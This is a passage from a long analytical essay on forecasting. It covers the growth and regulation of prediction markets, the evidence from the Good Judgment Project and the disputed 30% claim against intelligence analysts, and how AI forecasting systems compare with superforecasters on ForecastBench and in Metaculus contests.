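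The CFTC has started to respond by requiring exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). On December 4, 2026, it also approved a rule on how it will judge contracts that involve terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts (CoinLab, 2026, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*), the subjects that led to the cancellation of the Policy Analysis Market. But Polymarket's main exchange, where the Maduro and Zelensky bets took place, is outside the CFTC's system, and Americans can reach it by disguising their location.

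### Who uses the odds

One argument that all this betting serves the public is that it gives news readers free odds, which traders update within minutes. Kalshi has deals to supply its odds to CNN and CNBC, and Reuters, Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* have cited prediction markets on subjects such as Taiwan, tariffs and the 2026 war with Iran. *How Prediction Markets Are Becoming an Information Source for US Voters* (Bashir, 2026) reports that in a poll of 1,000 likely voters, 19% said they looked at the odds without betting. Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, commissioned the poll.

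Prediction markets are sometimes more accurate than expert commentary. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the idea that Trump would strike Iran's nuclear program, while markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week and the bombers were already on their way. Schwarz also credits the markets on tariffs, which drew $144 million, with giving businesses accurate information that they could act on and couldn't easily get elsewhere.

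The case against these markets is that bettors decide which questions get asked. Of about 194,000 markets from 2024 to early 2026, Schwarz found 6,797 (about 3.5%) that could be useful to anyone other than a bettor. Monthly trading on those 6,797 markets peaked at $534 million around the 2024 election and was about $466 million in early 2026, even though the industry had grown several times over. Their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025.

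Even among the useful markets, much of the money adds little to existing forecasts. Schwarz found $1.25 billion in markets on recessions, inflation and similar outcomes, but 85% of it was on US interest rates, which futures traders already forecast. Another 2,821 markets covered risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures. These helped people follow a crisis, but Schwarz found no market that was the first to reveal one, because a story has to be big before enough people will bet on it.

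The 2008 statement had mentioned flu outbreaks, and Kalshi tried something very similar in 2021, when it opened weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations. The markets attracted an average of $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, traders put the chance that German cases would pass a certain threshold at 3%, and cases passed it. A government could have addressed the lack of bettors by subsidizing each market with a few thousand dollars, as Hanson's scoring rule allows. It was harder to find an institution that would use the forecasts, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted them.

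Documented uses of market prices in public decisions are very hard to find. Schwarz names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries of the Iran markets, but gives no example of an official who changed course because of a price. Officials surely see the odds on television, and some influence would go unrecorded. But Metaculus, where Schwarz used to work, is a forecasting site without betting, and officials seem to have neglected it too. It has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on health, technology and global risks over more than ten years, and Schwarz says institutions have made minimal use of them. This suggests that distaste for gambling isn't the only reason for officials' indifference.

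Schwarz hopes that betting will make probabilities familiar, first in the news and then in offices. That could happen, and two years of mass use is a short time to judge it. But growth in football betting alone wouldn't be enough, and so far the useful markets haven't grown along with the rest.

### Public markets on the four tests

Election market prices are about as accurate as properly corrected polls, so they still have some value for readers who don't know how to correct a poll. The exchanges claim much more than this. Polymarket's chief executive has called it "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now," but neither exchange has published a comparison that would justify that claim.

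An exchange can list almost any question with a clear outcome, but prices are most trustworthy for events that are coming soon, well known and easy to settle. A health ministry's questions are often about events with none of these qualities.

Public markets are the first of these technologies to survive without research grants or an advocate inside an organization. They survive because their customers enjoy betting, so their survival doesn't show that institutions want the forecasts. News organizations do seem to want them, though partly because odds that change every minute are engaging to watch on television.

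The evidence is weakest on whether prediction markets improve public decisions, which was the main concern of "The Promise of Prediction Markets" (2008). The paper argued that legal barriers were preventing this improvement. Those barriers have largely come down, for far bigger markets than the paper proposed, but no public decision has yet clearly improved as a result.

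## Superforecasting: the intelligence tournament and its aftermath

Public exchanges let anyone bet, on the assumption that losses will drive bad forecasters away. The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed a more direct method, which is to ask people for probabilities, score their answers, and keep the people who score best.

Tetlock began in the 1980s by collecting forecasts from 284 experts who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He scored the forecasts against what happened and published the results in 2005 in the book *Expert Political Judgment*.

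### Experts, chimps and simple rules

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the usual summary of the book, that subject specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps." Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same, and the chimp represents chance, or a one-in-three probability for each answer.

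The average expert did about as well as chance, but Tetlock found two kinds of expert. Those who explained everything with one big idea did no better than chance, while those who drew on many ideas and kept qualifying their conclusions did slightly better. Even the second group struggled to beat crude rules such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue," and statistical models fitted to past data did better still.

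Many people also remember the book as showing that amateurs match experts. When technicalities and colleagues re-examined it, they found that the "dilettantes" in its main comparison were people with PhDs forecasting outside their own area. A China specialist was therefore about as good on Russia as a Russia specialist. Undergraduates did far worse than either. So knowledge did help, but specializing beyond the level of a well-informed observer of politics added little.

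Professional intelligence analysts may forecast better than Tetlock's experts. An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options describes a study of real strategic intelligence forecasts. The analysts' forecasts explained about three times as much of the variation in outcomes as those of the experts in Tetlock's book, and they also far surpassed the best of his statistical models. But the analysts and experts answered different questions, and the article warns against declaring a winner.

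### The tournament

Starting in 2011, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university-based teams to compete at forecasting world events. The teams had to submit a probability for every open question every day, and could recruit forecasters and combine their answers however they liked. IARPA dropped all but one team after the second year, as Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* recounts, and funded the remaining team until 2015.

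The questions had to have clear answers by a fixed date. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012, and he did. Another was whether the European Union would make Serbia an official candidate for membership by December 31, 2011. The answer was no, because Serbia became a candidate two months after the deadline.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the tournament had 199 questions in its first two years. They stayed open for an average of 102 days, ranging from 2 to 418. Over all four years, the forecasters made more than a million forecasts.

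IARPA used Brier's original formula, which runs from 0 to 2, and averaged each score over the days a question was open, so forecasters who were right early got lower, better scores. On the 0-to-1 scale common today, if the event happens, someone who says 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the next 50 scores 0.16 and then 0.01, an average of 0.085, while someone who says 90% from the start averages 0.01.

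Averaging scores over days has a flaw. When an event can end a question early, forecasters do best by exaggerating its chances. In an extreme case, a prime minister has a 50% chance of resigning tomorrow and will otherwise certainly stay for the remaining 99 days of the question. Today's forecast then determines the whole score if the prime minister resigns, but only a hundredth of it otherwise. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% therefore does best by answering about 99%. Real questions were much less lopsided, but many asked whether something would happen by a given date.

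### How the Good Judgment Project won

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the surviving team, the Good Judgment Project, at the University of Pennsylvania. The project's pooled forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

The volunteers were unrepresentative of the public. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training, 83% were men, and their average age was 36. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

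The project randomly assigned people to different conditions, which makes it possible to identify what caused some of its success. Some people got about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to consider how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Some people worked alone, while others worked in online teams where they could share articles and criticize one another's reasoning.

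At the end of the first year, the project named its best 60 forecasters, five from each of its twelve conditions, superforecasters and put them in five teams of their own. The table shows average scores from the second year on questions that were open for at least a month. The scores are half the published figures, to match today's version of the Brier score.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
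|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, an untrained person working alone barely beat the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as that person was in the last. (People chose which questions to answer, and these averages don't correct for it. Corrected scores still put the superforecasters far ahead.)

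Training lowered the error scores of people working alone by 8 or 9%, which is remarkable for 45 minutes' work, but it made little consistent difference within teams. Teamwork had a larger effect, lowering the last-week error scores of untrained people by almost 40%.

The tournament's first year included a condition much like Delphi, in which people worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts. They forecast more accurately than people who couldn't see it, and people in teams did better still. Dalkey's students had gained nothing from exchanging reasons, but the tournament's teams had months to look things up, and members who commented more were somewhat more accurate.

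These are scores for individuals, though. Working in a team can make each member more accurate while making their mistakes more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging their forecasts. Individual scores don't show which effect is larger.

The size of the superforecasters' lead is also hard to interpret. Top scorers normally fall back toward the average in their next trial, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters did not, two years in a row. That is strong evidence of skill. But they joined elite teams at the same time, and no randomly chosen group of superforecasters was left out for comparison, so better teamwork may have hidden some of the decline.

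*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone et al., 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people to find out what made some forecasters more accurate. The better forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, took longer over each question, and revised their forecasts more often. A model combining these factors had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it explained about 41% of the variation between people. One skeptic, David Manheim, has reduced superforecasting to intelligence, open-mindedness and caring about the result. That is a weak objection if the aim is to find good forecasters, since few institutions select people for all three.

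### Pushing an average toward certainty

The project's formula for combining forecasts gave more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. It then pushed the average away from 50%. If p is the average and a is a number greater than 1, the adjusted forecast is:

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

Pushing the average forecast further from 50% can make it more accurate, because forecasters may each hold evidence the others lack. Suppose two people both start at 50% on whether a government will fall. One studies its finances and the other its coalition partners, and each finds evidence that brings them to 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. The plain average stays at 70% because neither person knows what the other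 found.

If the forecasters had instead read the same newspaper article, 70% would already be right, and pushing it to 84% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23. Leaving the average at 70% when the right answer is 84% does about as much harm, worsening the expected score from 0.13 to 0.15. How far to push the average therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share, and teams that have already pooled their evidence should need a smaller push.

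Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, tested whether machine learning could improve on this, using 694,442 of the project's forecasts on 303 questions. Martin's version of the formula averaged the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question. The least accurate person got a tenth of the weight of the most accurate one, and the same range of weights applied to how often people updated. The exponent was 1.5, which turns 70% into 78%. On a measure of how well forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't, where 1 is perfect, the formula scored 0.985. None of the machine-learning models beat it, even though all of them used its output. (The score flatters everyone, because it includes forecasts made just before a question closed.)

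### The claim about secret information

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat intelligence analysts who had secret information by 30%. It seems to have started with David Ignatius's November 2013 column in The Washington Post, *More Chatter Than Needed*. Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts, and attributed the figure to an unnamed participant in the project. The column was about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, and Ignatius used the figure to argue that more data doesn't mean better judgment.

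The 30% figure spread quickly. By April 2014 The Washington Times (2014) was repeating an NPR report that the top 1% of forecasters were 30% more accurate than people with classified information. Its example was a pharmacist who did a little research on Google.

In 2015, Seth Goldstein and colleagues wrote the study that people now cite, but they never published it. Their data ran from August 2013 to May 2014, so the column can't have relied on the finished study. Its likely source is an acknowledged leak of earlier results. A 2017 paper by members of the project nevertheless cited the study for the claim that superforecasters had beaten analysts by roughly 30%.

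Goldstein and colleagues compared forecasts by the project's volunteers and by intelligence analysts on 139 questions. The analysts used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market on the government's classified network. The project's best formula for pooling forecasts had an average error score of 0.15, about 35% lower than that market's 0.23. But the gap nearly disappeared when the volunteers also used a market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

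None of these is a test of superforecasters alone, because the best formula drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. Even the skeptical review by technicalities and colleagues got this wrong at first. They corrected it after a reader objected and Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool. The following year, a market restricted to superforecasters did about as well as the best formula, so superforecasters might well have beaten the analysts too, but nobody ran that comparison.

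The comparison was also a poor test of expertise. Analysts specialize, and someone who follows the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the ruble in a spare few minutes. The market was thinly traded. The volunteers were paid, while the analysts may have had little reason to try hard. People also tend to give secret information more weight than it deserves.

Only the comparison between the two markets holds up. Outsiders with no access to secrets did about as well as insiders who had it, which is still surprising. The result may be due as much to the questions as to the forecasters, since IARPA had to choose questions that the public could research.

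Even after the claim was corrected, Martin repeated in January 2026 that the project was more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information.

### Comparisons with experts and reports

Analysts mostly write reports, so scoring those would be a fairer test of the intelligence agencies. Stastny and Lehner (2018) did this in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* and found the internal prediction market more accurate than the reports. But reports use phrases such as "it is likely that," so the researchers had readers convert the wording into percentages. The reports' average score depended heavily on the reader, ranging from 0.145 to 0.362. Readers who were better forecasters themselves also made the reports look more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98.

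Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, added that the market's traders had chosen to take part, could revise their forecasts, and got regular feedback. An analyst answering an urgent request from a policymaker may have no chance to revise. Stastny and Lehner also found that reading the reports didn't make people's own forecasts more accurate on average. This finding doesn't depend on translating the reports' words, but it is weak evidence because there were only a few readers.

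A better baseline would need the agencies' help. Friedman and Zeckhauser complain in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community doesn't systematically check the accuracy of its estimates. Claims that analysts are good or bad at forecasting therefore rest on a few cases.

In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found outside intelligence analysis, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished extension of that study, the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, the forecasters did about 3% better.

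Designated top forecasters also have less of an advantage on some platforms. In Foretell, a Georgetown University tournament, another team's relative score was four times better than the "top forecasters" team's. The reviewers were about one-third confident that subject knowledge, basic training and regular practice are enough to match the best forecasters.

### Which questions the record covers

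The evidence for superforecasting comes mostly from questions that were settled within a few months. In the project's data, forecasts were made between 1 and 549 days (about a year and a half) before a question closed. In Tetlock's older study, which covered longer periods, experts' accuracy fell toward chance at about five years. Superforecasters might stay accurate further ahead than that, but the tournament's data can't show whether they do.

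A much larger analysis appeared in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, it covered about a million settled questions and contracts on four public platforms, over periods from hours to years. The forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. The analysis concerns crowds in general rather than superforecasters, and good overall calibration can hide errors on the subjects that matter most.

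Some philosophers have doubted that a probability means anything for a unique event such as a particular coup. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe this dispute and offer a practical answer by showing that forecasts of such events can improve. Forecasters can be scored across a hundred different events, though not on a single coup. This works only if people can determine whether the events happened. The tournament never included questions such as whether a sanctions policy is "working" or what an adversary intends, which take up much of officials' time.

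Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, names two other limits in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. Superforecasters add little where public probabilities are already plentiful, as with oil prices, or where public information is scarce, as when governments base decisions on secrets. The second limit is hard to reconcile with the popular version of the 30% claim.

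The first is hard to reconcile with the company's own showcase. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* claims that superforecasters have consistently beaten financial markets on US interest-rate decisions, a subject with some of the best public odds available. In September 2025 they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's odds were in the low 90s. They were right, but compared with a market price of 92%, their forecast improved the Brier score by only 0.0064, and forecasts of 100% are well calibrated only if they are right every time.

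### Governments try it

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA launched the internal market in 2010, and employees traded with points rather than money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

The market needed an agency to take it over once the research was done. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's most senior assessments, took it on but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system wasn't a research agency's job, and the funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates over its lifetime, or about once for every 10,000 to 19,000 forecasts.

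Agencies circulated the tournament's training material to analysts, but none of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use the tournament's forecasts in a finished report. One analyst had assumed that the people using the prediction market were bored colleagues without "an actual job." Sixty percent of those interviewed blamed bureaucratic politics, and 56% blamed a lack of interest among decision-makers. Corporate prediction markets met much the same obstacles. Only 8% of those interviewed said the tools were hard to use.

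The British government started later, and its project continued beyond a trial. In April 2020 it opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting site with questions on subjects such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and COVID-19 infection rates. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reported that 1,300 forecasters made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. That is about eight each, which is few for a method that depends on frequent updating and long personal records. But the site had a permanent owner, the office that sets standards for British intelligence assessment. INFER (2023), the American platform that began sharing questions with Cosmic Bazaar, reported that the British site had 2,000 members.

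INFER grew out of Foretell, moved to the University of Maryland, and in 2024 moved to RAND, where Delphi had begun some seventy years earlier. RAND renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and RAND (2025) still aimed to make it "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions." It has since closed, and RAND gives no reason in its read-only archive, which lists 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people over seven seasons.

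People who study these failures continue to propose new attempts. Perry World House (2022), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended a new platform in a central intelligence office and preferred pooled forecasts to a market. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that a research center work with agencies on questions tied to their existing briefings. Sixty percent of the officials in the interview study would go further and require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Other officials thought analysts would treat this requirement as a formality.

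Private clients can still buy forecasts from Good Judgment, which takes its questions from decision-makers. Alexander estimates that a forecast from a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A large bank or a ministry can easily afford that, so the price can't explain why so few of them use superforecasters routinely. The delay may matter more, since many decisions must be made sooner.

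### Looking for a changed decision

Even after fifteen years, it is hard to find good examples of a government or company doing something different because of a superforecast. RAND's impact overview (2024) is typical of what exists. It describes forecasts on Russian propaganda in Germany and on China's efforts to build advanced chipmaking machines, and says they are expected to "help inform proposed policy actions," but it doesn't name any action that anyone took.

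Secrecy or commercial confidentiality could be hiding some successes. But one official in the interview study advised supporters to collect anecdotes of forecasts that had affected senior policymakers' decisions, because a few of those would persuade more analysts than any accuracy study. This advice suggests that supporters had few such anecdotes already.

Another official argued that most high-stakes choices in foreign policy don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That is sometimes true, as it was for the fruit grower worried about frost, but not always. If the risk of invasion doubles, that ought to change how much a government spends on evacuation plans, even if its policy stays the same. The objection works better against the tournament's choice of questions, since few were tied to a decision anyone was about to make.

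There is better evidence of an effect on the forecasters. Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. Harford suggests this is because good forecasting requires an open mind, and argues that making a forecast can be worth more than the forecast itself. The scoring probably helps too, since a partisan who is 95% sure of a disaster that never happens receives a heavy and visible penalty.

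*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presented tournaments as a way to make public debate more honest, because rival camps would have to state what they expected and accept the score. So far the people who agree to those terms are mostly volunteers who enjoy forecasting, while prominent commentators have little to gain from a public record of their mistakes.

### Superforecasting on the four tests

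Superforecasting has the strongest evidence of accuracy of any method since MYCIN. The project tested training and teamwork in randomized experiments on real events, and the forecasters it selected remained accurate. They have a large advantage over other volunteers, but an advantage over specialists is unproven, and the 30% figure is not evidence of one.

Superforecasting works on questions about politics, economics and public health over weeks and months, provided that the questions can be written to have clear answers. The credibility of claims about what will happen in ten years comes from forecasts on questions that closed in a hundred days.

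Governments have used crowd forecasting more willingly than conditional markets, yet two American platforms have closed, and the first had almost no visible effect on the reports it was meant to improve. The internal market closed even though its forecasts met the standards of the agency that paid for them. Britain's site shows that a permanent owner helps.

The promise that better forecasts would lead to better decisions remains almost untested. IARPA spent four years carefully measuring which forecasts were more accurate. Nobody ran a comparable experiment in which some officials got the forecasts and others didn't, although it would have needed far fewer than a million forecasts.

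## AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster can research a question and give a probability within an hour, while a team of superforecasters can take weeks. In 2024 these systems were clearly worse at forecasting than the best people. By the summer of 2026 the two main public comparisons no longer showed a clear difference between the best systems and top human forecasters, though people still argue about what those comparisons measure.

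### From a question to a probability

A language model on its own has no information about events after its training ended, so builders add a research procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the procedure of Cassi AI, whose system then ranked highest on that test.

One question Harford mentions is whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before it reaches a ceasefire with Russia. For a question like this, Cassi's system first generates smaller questions and search queries. These might cover whether Ukrainian law allows elections under martial law, when martial law next comes up for renewal, and how the ceasefire talks are going. The system then retrieves articles and filters out those that are irrelevant or too old, since a model could easily treat last winter's report of imminent talks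 as current. Several models process the remaining articles, and each produces a probability. Another language model then uses their reasoning to produce the combined forecast.

Suppose four models answer 3%, 4%, 5% and 20%, and a last model reads their reasons and gives the final forecast. The mean of the four answers is 8% and the median is 4.5%. If the 20% came from an outdated article that slipped through the filter, the last model can ignore it and answer 4%, but the median is already almost as close. Reading the reasons helps more if the outlier is right, for example because only that model found a report that parliament had set an election date. The last model can then raise its forecast, while the median is still 4.5%. But a bad argument can also persuade the last model, as it can a Delphi panel.

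The procedure built around a language model greatly affects how well it forecasts. In October 2026 the best specialized systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench's index, while ordinary language models scored a little over 61. Alexander estimates that the ordinary models are only about six months behind the specialized systems, so builders have to keep improving their procedures to stay ahead.

Much of AI systems' advantage over human forecasters comes from how much they can read. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he retracted this claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Human forecasters often rely on judgment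 because a full analysis would take too long, whereas a language model can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week.

Bots also cost far less than superforecaster teams. The makers of the best bots in one 2025 tournament reported spending about $1.40 a question on computing, so a thousand forecasts would cost about $1,400. Alexander puts the cost of a single forecast from a superforecaster team at thousands of dollars. The $1.40 excludes the work of building the bot, but that need not be expensive either, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in a spring 2026 tournament.

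### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark whose questions are about events that haven't happened yet. The research group Epoch AI notes that a model therefore can't have seen the answers in training.

Each round has 500 questions, split evenly between "dataset" and "market" questions. Software generates the dataset questions from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. These suit language models well, because answering them often takes little more than looking up past data and working out how often similar changes have occurred. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgment about a one-off event.

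AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May 2026. In July the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and that Cassi's was the first named system to rank above them on market questions. A test of whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap of the size observed could easily arise by chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

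A high p-value means only that the test didn't detect a difference between two forecasters. They may still differ in skill, and a small test often misses real differences. The superforecasters' result on market questions comes from just 57 resolved questions, which count for half of their overall score. Their 521 dataset questions make up the other half.

### How the scoring works

On market questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose the market puts an event at 60%, a forecaster says 70%, and it happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.09 and the market's is 0.16, so the adjusted score is −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters averaged −0.0173 on their 57 questions.

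ForecastBench then converts the scores to an index. Kučinskas and colleagues define it as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Harford's figures from October 2026 correspond to these Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
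| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Ordinary language models | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always saying 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

The score of 68.9 is for the median forecast of a group of 39 superforecasters, though Harford attributes it to the typical superforecaster. The median should be more accurate than most of the group's members, so the tie is more impressive than his description suggests.

An index score of 68.9 is what a forecaster would get by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't. It is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right. Harford concludes that people and machines are both much closer to dart-throwing chimps than to perfection. That may be too harsh, because perfection may not be possible. If every event had either a 70% or a 30% chance of happening, the best possible forecaster would have a Brier score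 of 0.21 and an index of only 54.

The index also rewards exaggeration on a single question, because there it reduces to the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58 by forecasting 70%, but 70 by forecasting 100%. After a reader pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that its announcement had wrongly claimed otherwise. The flaw doesn't affect the rankings, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

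Scores from different months aren't comparable, either. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts in 2024 and never changed them. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, found the reason. Before taking the square root, the software adds back the market's average error across the whole pool of questions. That error rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions came in:

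April: 0.056 − 0.017 = 0.039, which gives an index of about 80

August: 0.077 − 0.017 = 0.060, which gives an index of about 76

So the decline reflects harder questions for everyone.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment objects most strongly to the old human baseline. In July 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, so a tie with them doesn't show that AI would tie with superforecasters working as they normally do.

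The difficulty adjustment holds up fairly well. *The copier line* tested whether the superforecasters' mix of easy and hard market questions had distorted their result, and correcting for the mix moved their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But subtracting the market's error assumes that beating the market was as hard in 2024 as in 2026, and markets may have become better or worse in between.

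The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it promised a new round of superforecasts for fall 2026. No results appear to have come out by early December. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same flaw if the superforecasters again answer only once. It would prefer a continuing contest with updated forecasts, on questions chosen by decision-makers.

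Its complaint about the existing questions is partly justified. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can research such questions with a sports database or climate records, so the questions are a poor test of judgment about unprecedented events.

Another objection is that, with hundreds of entries, some will look good by luck. *The copier line* compared 527 entries with the market prices they had seen, and none demonstrably beat the price after correction for the number of tests. Before that correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the entries that were not clearly worse than the market.

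The analysis still gives weight to the superforecasters and Cassi because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reason is strong for the superforecasters, who qualified on their records in earlier tournaments. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute named Cassi after seeing it at the top of the same leaderboard, where a lucky entry would also appear.

The third dispute is about whether models copy market prices. ForecastBench gives its entrants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments lowered their score.

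But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, both well above 70.9. Even copying the newer price on the due date would have scored only about 72.3. Copying one market price therefore can't explain the top scores, though a system might do well by combining prices from several markets. A company that already has access to those markets would gain less from such a system than its score suggests.

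The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, where market odds are easy to find. According to Good Judgment, the system did only as well as the market, and its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." A system like that is most useful on the many questions that have no market, where it would have to forecast without market odds.

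### Professionals against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus has a newer human baseline because each season it recruits professional forecasters, people with excellent records on the site. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest, in which ten professionals answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which meets one of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers.

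Metaculus picked the ten best bots on a separate set of questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. Each side's forecast on a yes/no question was the median of its members' answers. The score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probabilities each side gave to what happened. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

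The results below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have assigned to an outcome that the professionals put at 80%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
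| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The gap had nearly closed by summer 2026. The professionals led the bots by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935, so the lead is no evidence that they were better, though the result doesn't establish an exact tie either. In spring the margin of error ran from a professional lead of about 4.9 points to a bot lead of about 2.4, and the improvement from spring to summer was not statistically significant.

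Individual rankings look better for people. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. But one person's rank over a single season depends a good deal on luck, and with more entrants, it is more likely that one will finish near the top by luck.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far behind the team of ten. Weak bots pull the median away from the right answer if they tend to miss in the same direction, and many of them run on the same few models.

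To score well, bots also have to avoid rare, large losses. Under this kind of score, raising a forecast from 98% to 99.9% gains about 2 points if the event happens and loses about 300 if it doesn't. More than a third of the prize-winning bots in fall 2025 therefore had a fixed limit on how close their forecasts could get to 0% or 100%. This limits the loss when a bot has misread a question or relied on an old news story.

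De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their own analysis. A tie between professionals and bots is therefore partly a tie between people who use language models and language models working alone. That is the right comparison for anyone deciding whether to pay human forecasters, but it is weaker evidence of how good unaided human judgment is.

### The 2026 Metaculus Cups

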